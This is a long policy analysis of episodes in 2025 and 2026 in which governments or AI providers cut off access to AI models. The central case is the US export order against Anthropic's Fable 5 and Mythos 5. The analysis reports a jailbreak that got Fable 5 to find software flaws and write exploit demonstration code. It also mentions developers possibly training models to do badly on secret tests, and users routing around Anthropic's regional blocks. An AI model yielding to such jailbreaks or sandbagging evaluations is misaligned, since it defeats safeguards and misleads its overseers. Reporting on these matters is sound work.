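Ten days before the order, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

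All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), which quoted Trump's worry about anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China. The review period was also reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

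The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. A more immediate problem was that the scheme did not exist yet. Agencies had until 1 August to design it, so when officials became alarmed about Fable 5 in the second week of June, they had no agreed test or procedure for acting on the result.

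Trump signed a second document on 5 June, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. According to Chatham House, it also told them to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models a week later.

### The events of 12 June

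Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic.

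*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the matter reached the White House almost by chance. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

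Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. By this account, the deadline passed almost three hours before any legal order arrived, though some reports say the 90-minute deadline was in the Commerce Department's letter. Anthropic spent part of the afternoon arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

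Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times.

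The restriction depended on people's legal status as well as their location. Export rules treat US citizens and lawful permanent residents alike, so a Canadian with a green card could still have used Fable 5, but one on a temporary work visa could not, even in Anthropic's offices. Many of the company's staff were born abroad and needed the models for their work, and some of them were presumably best placed to repair the safeguards.

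By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for all users. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this "to ensure compliance", and it later explained that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. That is easy to believe for Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for, but each organisation would have had to keep its foreign employees from using the model at a few hours' notice. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. It might therefore be able to obey a similar order more selectively.

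### How a private letter became an export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally works out from the published rules whether it needs a licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

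BIS can skip that process with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. These letters are common in the chip trade, where BIS has sent them to Nvidia and others about sales to China. They usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

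Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the Commerce Department to issue a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

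To reach foreigners inside the United States, the department also needed the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving a controlled blueprint to a Brazilian colleague in Texas counts as exporting it to Brazil.

The department's reasoning is weakest at the last step, which is to show that letting somebody use a hosted model releases the technology. A Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

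The department could answer that using a model can give away the technology. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

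*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a different argument the government could make. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore be an export. This argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers, as the controlled item.

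Rozenshtein still thought the legal basis was at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the supply chain designation. I think he is right about the model's weights, and so about Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly. The case for controlling ordinary users' access is much weaker. It is weakest for users in friendly countries, because the military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered the whole world.

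Under a published export rule, BIS would instead have described the technical features that make a model dangerous, and every developer whose model had them would have needed a licence. Mayer Brown suggested using 0Y521, a control-list category for new technologies that BIS has not yet classified. Companies could have checked their models against the rule and told BIS where it was wrong. The Biden administration issued a broadly similar rule for model weights in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind it.

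The government can fairly argue that a quick letter was justified because publishing rules takes time, and months of consultation are no use if a dangerous tool is already in public hands. But this does not justify leaving the letter unexplained, since a company that does not know what the danger is cannot easily remove it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

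Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### Why the government acted

The official explanation for the order is the jailbreak. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown the safeguards could fail in a way that allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to "fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

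Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account of the weakness. It says the method got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She got the report from Anthropic, but that does not affect her point that defenders ask models for this sort of help every day.

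The government's argument is strongest if it was more worried about the next jailbreak than about this one. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from accessing a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. An official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. If so, a small hole in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because anyone who finds a bigger one gets the use of a more capable model. However, Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

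Anthropic could not have trained a new filter in 90 minutes, but it could have switched Fable 5 off for a few days while it worked on one. It seems to have underestimated how much officials wanted to see it take the report seriously.

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to vetted organisations. Its inclusion fits better with a second account, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This account comes from a person familiar with the matter, quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

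Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, report that some weeks earlier Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

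The *Post* also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is correct, the jailbreak prompted a decision that part of the government already wanted. The provision Lutnick cited, on military intelligence in China and Russia, is consistent with this account, though his lawyers may have chosen it because it could take effect fastest.

The third account is that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order and writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Sacks denied any connection, saying the administration valued Anthropic's technical skill and thought the problem "should be easily resolved".

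Later events mostly support Sacks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be odd if it were pursuing a vendetta, and in the meantime it held back an OpenAI model even though OpenAI was on good terms with the White House. Still, Anthropic received an order backed by the threat of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request. The quarrel probably affected how patient officials were with Amodei's assurances, even if it did not cause the order.

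### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those, and Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5.

The government settled for less than it had sought. Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier that detects the method in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and passes whatever it blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

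Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give its own foreign staff access to Mythos 5, along with organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

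The more dangerous model came back first because it had few users and officials could approve them by name, while the public model could not return until the new filter was ready.

In return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026). The German broadcaster DW also lists a promise to look for security problems proactively. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, engineers to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that officials and companies have a shared measure in future disputes.

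Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Partly for this reason, lifting the controls did not restore the situation of 11 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign bank, but it kept "coordinating" with the government over which partners could have the model. Quartz (2026) reported that only a narrow group of American organisations had access on 9 July.

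### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced three new models in the GPT-5.6 series and gave about 20 organisations access. It had shown the government its plans beforehand, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved each customer individually.

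OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want officials' control over early access to become "the long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It described the limited release as a short-term step and the best route to a wide release, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

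CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and named Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as the officials involved.

The executive order provides for companies and officials to choose early partners together, but it doesn't let officials decide when a model can be released to the public, and section 3(c) disclaims any such power. OpenAI agreed to wait, though it could have refused, since nobody has pointed to a law that required it to. It made that decision two weeks after its main rival, Anthropic, had lost two models in one evening. A person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted to Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House" after that.

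The episode also weakens the claim that no other company's models matched Anthropic's. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, was competitive on one hacking benchmark with the version of Mythos that Anthropic had previewed in April, while producing about a third as much text. A rule that applied only to Anthropic would therefore have been out of date within the month.

### The review of new models since August

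The administration showed its draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August. That day, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Later that month, an official said it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

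There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an adversary could learn from the list which attacks the United States fears most. The executive order classifies the tests for reasons like these, but it does not require secrecy about the procedure, such as how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked in September for the framework to be published. Open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, so the large companies knew rules that their smaller competitors might have to follow.

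As of December 2026, the federal review of powerful new models is formally voluntary, but a developer that skips it risks export controls. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the voluntary route, and that companies now knew this.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, as important for AI governance well beyond the state. The law, whose full title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly about disclosure. The EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, under powers published in the AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts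 this with Washington, where the threshold is classified and the government examines models first.

### Responses abroad

The order cut off allied governments that had just gained access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered it to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Canada had gained access the same month. The order also shut out foreign safety institutes, including Britain's, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

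The governments involved were trying to get back into the American system more than to leave it, but diplomacy produced little at first. Amodei, Altman and Trump all attended a meeting at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". After the controls ended, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A minister from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help set the standards rather than have them imposed.

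RUSI describes two projects to develop AI in Europe, both announced at around the time of the order. The Commission's European Technological Sovereignty Package includes support for AI tools developed in Europe and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier models need. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Plans of this size take more than a few weeks to draw up, so neither can have been a response to the order alone, but the order gave their supporters a much stronger argument.

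In Canada, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the cut-off a "massive wake-up call", according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. Gomez had a commercial reason to say this, since Cohere sells models to customers who want an alternative to the large American AI companies. Commentators without a commercial interest also concluded that middle powers need some guarantee of access to foreign models.

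The quickest alternative is a Chinese open-weight model. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Most of these choices predate the June order, and RUSI expects American restrictions to encourage more of them.

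### What the alternatives can replace

How well these models work as substitutes depends on the task. Open-weight models are usually estimated to trail the best closed ones by some months, though RUSI considers the data behind that estimate contested. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. For drafting, translation or everyday programming, that lag is tolerable in exchange for a model nobody can switch off. A company that lost Fable 5 in June could have done most such work with the models Anthropic or its competitors were selling the previous winter.

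Security work is harder to judge. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced everything in Amazon's report when Anthropic tested them. So foreigners already had a replacement for routine defence on the night of the order, and so did any attacker the order was meant to stop. But this shows only that Kimi could do the easy tasks. Anthropic chose the comparison to prove that the jailbreak was minor, and it did not test the ability to find flaws that experts have missed for decades, which is Mythos's main attraction.

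At that level, closed models were still ahead in the summer. RUSI found that some open models were approaching the most advanced models in cybersecurity tests but had not matched their deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. It also stressed that the software around a model and the skill of its operator matter a great deal. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an ordinary commercial model and its own custom software in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Defenders with enough staff can compensate for an older model in the same way.

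However, a few months' delay harms a defender more than it harms most users. If American banks can search their systems with Mythos in June and a Belgian bank gets similar help from an open model in December, the Belgian bank is exposed for six months to anyone with the better tool. The European and British projects do not shorten that wait, because the Commission's package would fund only some of what a frontier laboratory needs and the British model had not yet been designed.

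Open weights also remove only part of the dependence, since Alibaba decides whether to publish the next version of Qwen. A government that relies on Chinese models needs Chinese companies to keep releasing their best ones openly. It may also have to satisfy the US government, which has not said how it will treat equally capable Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

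## Providers that withdrew service from customers

Providers have also cut off customers without any government ordering them to. Google declined to renew a Pentagon drone contract in 2018. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli intelligence unit, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using its services. Under Secretary Michael called Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon an "operational veto". These customers' responses to losing service are a fair test of how much veto power a provider has.

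### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the project covered thousands of hours of video from Iraq and Syria, and that the software helped drone operators identify what the cameras had recorded. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to win government customers.

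Google had kept the contract quiet. When it became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against it, according to The Intercept (2019). Management at first refused to give way (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract.

Google kept working on Project Maven until its contract with the Pentagon ended in March 2019, rather than withdrawing early. This gave the department nine months to find another provider. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI work.

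The protesters objected to the use of Google's technology in lethal operations. They could see that purpose in the contract, so they didn't need to find out how the Pentagon was using the software or prove that a particular image had led to a particular strike. A defender of the project could have answered that better image recognition might also stop a drone crew from mistaking a bystander for a target. Google gave up whatever influence it had over how well the software did that when it left the project.

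According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Palantir took over much of the work after Google left, and American forces fighting Iran have used its Maven Smart System, the targeting platform from which the Pentagon later removed Claude. Google's departure may have slowed the programme for a while, but the Pentagon went on to build something more ambitious than the project Google's staff had objected to.

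The protest affected Google more than the Pentagon, at least for a few years. A week after Greene's announcement, the company published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. In February 2025 Google removed its promise on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Fourteen months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

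### The phone recordings on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft faced a harder problem than Google had, because its customer was using ordinary cloud storage, which could hold any kind of data. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

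+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the arrangement to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Before that, the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

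Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly showed that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored on servers in the Netherlands in July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Sources also said that the unit had used them to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, and that officers in the West Bank searched them for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but had no good reason to. The Israeli army said that it follows international law and that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft's own records seem to contradict the second statement, since they later showed the defence ministry using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

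Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had not known of any such use, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. An Israeli intelligence source thought managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed, because the unit had told them that it was running out of storage space and that the files were audio.

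### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products once. After employees protested, it interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

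The August report led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, and this one found evidence for parts of the story within six weeks. Microsoft and the lawyers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in such investigations. Company records like these can show that a customer rents a huge amount of storage in the Netherlands and uses certain AI services, but not what is in the recordings.

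The journalists gave the second set of investigators something specific to look for. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, an email to staff, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information the company could not access under its privacy commitments. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably still have been relying on the May result.

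The first result may have a less flattering explanation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft headquarters had investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. Alon Haimovich, the head of the subsidiary, and several managers in its governance department left. According to the *Guardian*, investigators also considered whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military.

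When Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, it promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). An employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell the employer. A provider that relies on cleared staff to notice misuse, as OpenAI does at the Pentagon, could face the same problem.

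Microsoft also promised more thorough checks before it signs national security contracts, and opened an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These measures are sensible because Microsoft cannot read its customers' files, so it has to ask better questions before a sale and rely on its staff to raise concerns afterwards.

### What Microsoft disabled and where the data went

On 25 September 2025 Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He did not name the unit, and said only that the services included particular cloud storage and AI products. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company still provides the ministry with software, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and still helps to protect Israel from cyberattacks.

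Israeli officials seem to have had about a week's formal notice. Microsoft told them the week before the announcement that Unit 8200 had broken its terms, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, citing the *Guardian*. Microsoft says it discussed the decision with the ministry and gave officials the chance to show that their use had complied with the terms.

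The newspaper report gave Unit 8200 seven weeks' warning before Microsoft disabled the storage. An intelligence officer had told the journalists that the archive "isn't leaving Azure anytime soon", but the unit appears to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to extracts from the *Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* put the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes. There was probably little left in the storage when Microsoft disabled it.

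Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered the paper's questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data is now. It might not be on a commercial cloud. One source said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than paying Microsoft, although others said the archive was too big for the military's own machines.

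The Israeli military's wider move away from Microsoft is better documented. Globes reported estimates that by May 2026 defence units had shifted a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mostly with simpler products such as desktop software. The defence ministry was expected to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. Microsoft was also losing Israeli government business because Amazon and Google had won Nimbus, the state's main cloud contract, in 2021.

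Amazon and Google are also believed to have accepted terms that Microsoft did not. According to Globes, their agreements let the government collect data more freely and make it difficult for either company to cancel on its own. Under Nimbus they also built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Israeli officials had worried about such regulators for years, and in 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. If the recordings did go to a Nimbus provider's Israeli data centre, they are now on a service that is harder for the provider to withdraw and less exposed to European courts.

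No public evidence suggests that Unit 8200 has stopped recording calls or deleted the ones it had. Microsoft's action probably forced the unit to spend some money and move its data in a hurry, and the unit may have lost the use of some AI tools while it set up replacements. Microsoft only stopped providing a service that its own terms prohibited. Smith justified the decision narrowly, writing that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell.

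A supporter of Unit 8200 could object that Microsoft withdrew tools from an allied intelligence service during a war, largely because of a newspaper report and without looking at the data. That is a weakness in the process, but reading an intelligence agency's files to check compliance would have alarmed governments far more.

The restrictions may also have affected people outside the dispute. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* claimed that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to stop prosecutors from authenticating six recordings they want to use. The report is thin, but the problem it describes is plausible, because proving that a recording is genuine can require access to the system that stored it.

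### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had long refused to serve customers located in China. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a place where Claude is not available, including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also unsupported, but China has by far the most companies with foreign subsidiaries that might want Claude.

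Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the customer, whereas the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 depended on each user's nationality. Suppose a technology group in Hangzhou owns 60% of a payments company in Singapore. Anthropic's rule bars everyone at the payments company, including an American programmer, from using Claude at work, but a Chinese engineer at a German carmaker in Munich may use it. Under the June order, the American could have used Fable 5 but the engineer could not have.

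Anthropic's announcement does not say whether "indirectly" refers to control through a chain of majority stakes or to the resulting share of a company's value. If the Singapore company owns 60% of a start-up in Jakarta, the Hangzhou group controls the start-up through its majority stake in the Singapore company, but its share of the start-up's value is only 36%. The announcement's general wording about control suggests that the start-up is barred, and that a company with less than half its shares in Chinese hands could also be barred if a Chinese shareholder runs it in practice.

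Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their managers want. A foreign subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build products that serve the Chinese military. Anthropic also feared that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

The first reason explains why Anthropic looked at ownership and not at what each customer was doing. If the danger is what a government might demand later, a customer's good behaviour today offers little reassurance. But the rule also bars a great many companies that have done nothing wrong. The second reason is partly commercial, since a laboratory that distils Claude becomes a stronger competitor, but American officials are also worried about distillation.

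Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales to China based on who owns the customer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China at all, but people there already needed a virtual private network (VPN) and a foreign phone number to use ChatGPT. Notebookcheck, a technology site, estimated the revenue lost to the new rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

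The policy applied immediately, and the new terms took effect on 5 September, a day after the announcement. Companies that had built Claude into their products had no transition period for moving to another model. Anthropic might justify this for competitors, which could have used a long notice period to distil Claude as much as possible, but that reason would not apply to an ordinary business with a Chinese parent.

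### How Chinese companies kept using Claude

Anthropic can close an account within minutes, but identifying which accounts to close is much harder. A login or a payment card may show where a user claims to be, but not who owns the user's employer. Anthropic can see even less about a customer that buys Claude through a cloud company.

In July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant Financial, a payments group, had given employees corporate accounts that they accessed through an internal network connected to its Singapore company, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions but did not provide access itself. Other routes included VPNs and Microsoft's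 cloud.

According to Il Sole 24 Ore, this broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. Anthropic therefore had to enforce the rule itself, without help from customs officials or prosecutors. It expanded its detection systems and closed more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

Individual users in China often say that Anthropic suspends their accounts without warning, even when they have used a VPN and a foreign card. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes the resulting market. Sellers offer ready-made accounts on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. "Transfer stations" buy access to Claude abroad and resell it in small amounts to users in China. These resellers are in some ways worse for Anthropic than a Chinese customer who signs up honestly,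 because they send many people's requests through one account and Anthropic cannot tell who is making them.

In the summer of 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag people who were in China or connected to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, described it as an experiment from March meant to stop account abuse. *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, published by The Decoder, reports that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code and told them to delete Anthropic's models. An undisclosed check inside a tool that reads a company's source code would worry many customers, including ones Anthropic wants to keep.

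Anthropic's rule already prohibited Alibaba's employees from using Claude when Alibaba issued its own ban, but many of them were presumably using it anyway. A few weeks earlier, in mid-June, Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If the accusation is right, the rule had failed to prevent distillation, which was one of its purposes.

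Chinese companies had alternatives in Qwen and other domestic open-weight models. Ant and ByteDance employees still went to great trouble to use Claude, which suggests they thought it was noticeably better for programming. For them, the rule made Claude harder to get and less reliable, since an account could be closed at any time. The rule probably had more effect on smaller subsidiaries abroad, though the news doesn't cover companies that quietly comply. These subsidiaries have less to gain from evading the rule and more to lose from breaking a supplier's terms.

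## What the cases share and the precedents they set

In seven of the cases so far, somebody lost access to a provider's technology or had to wait for it.

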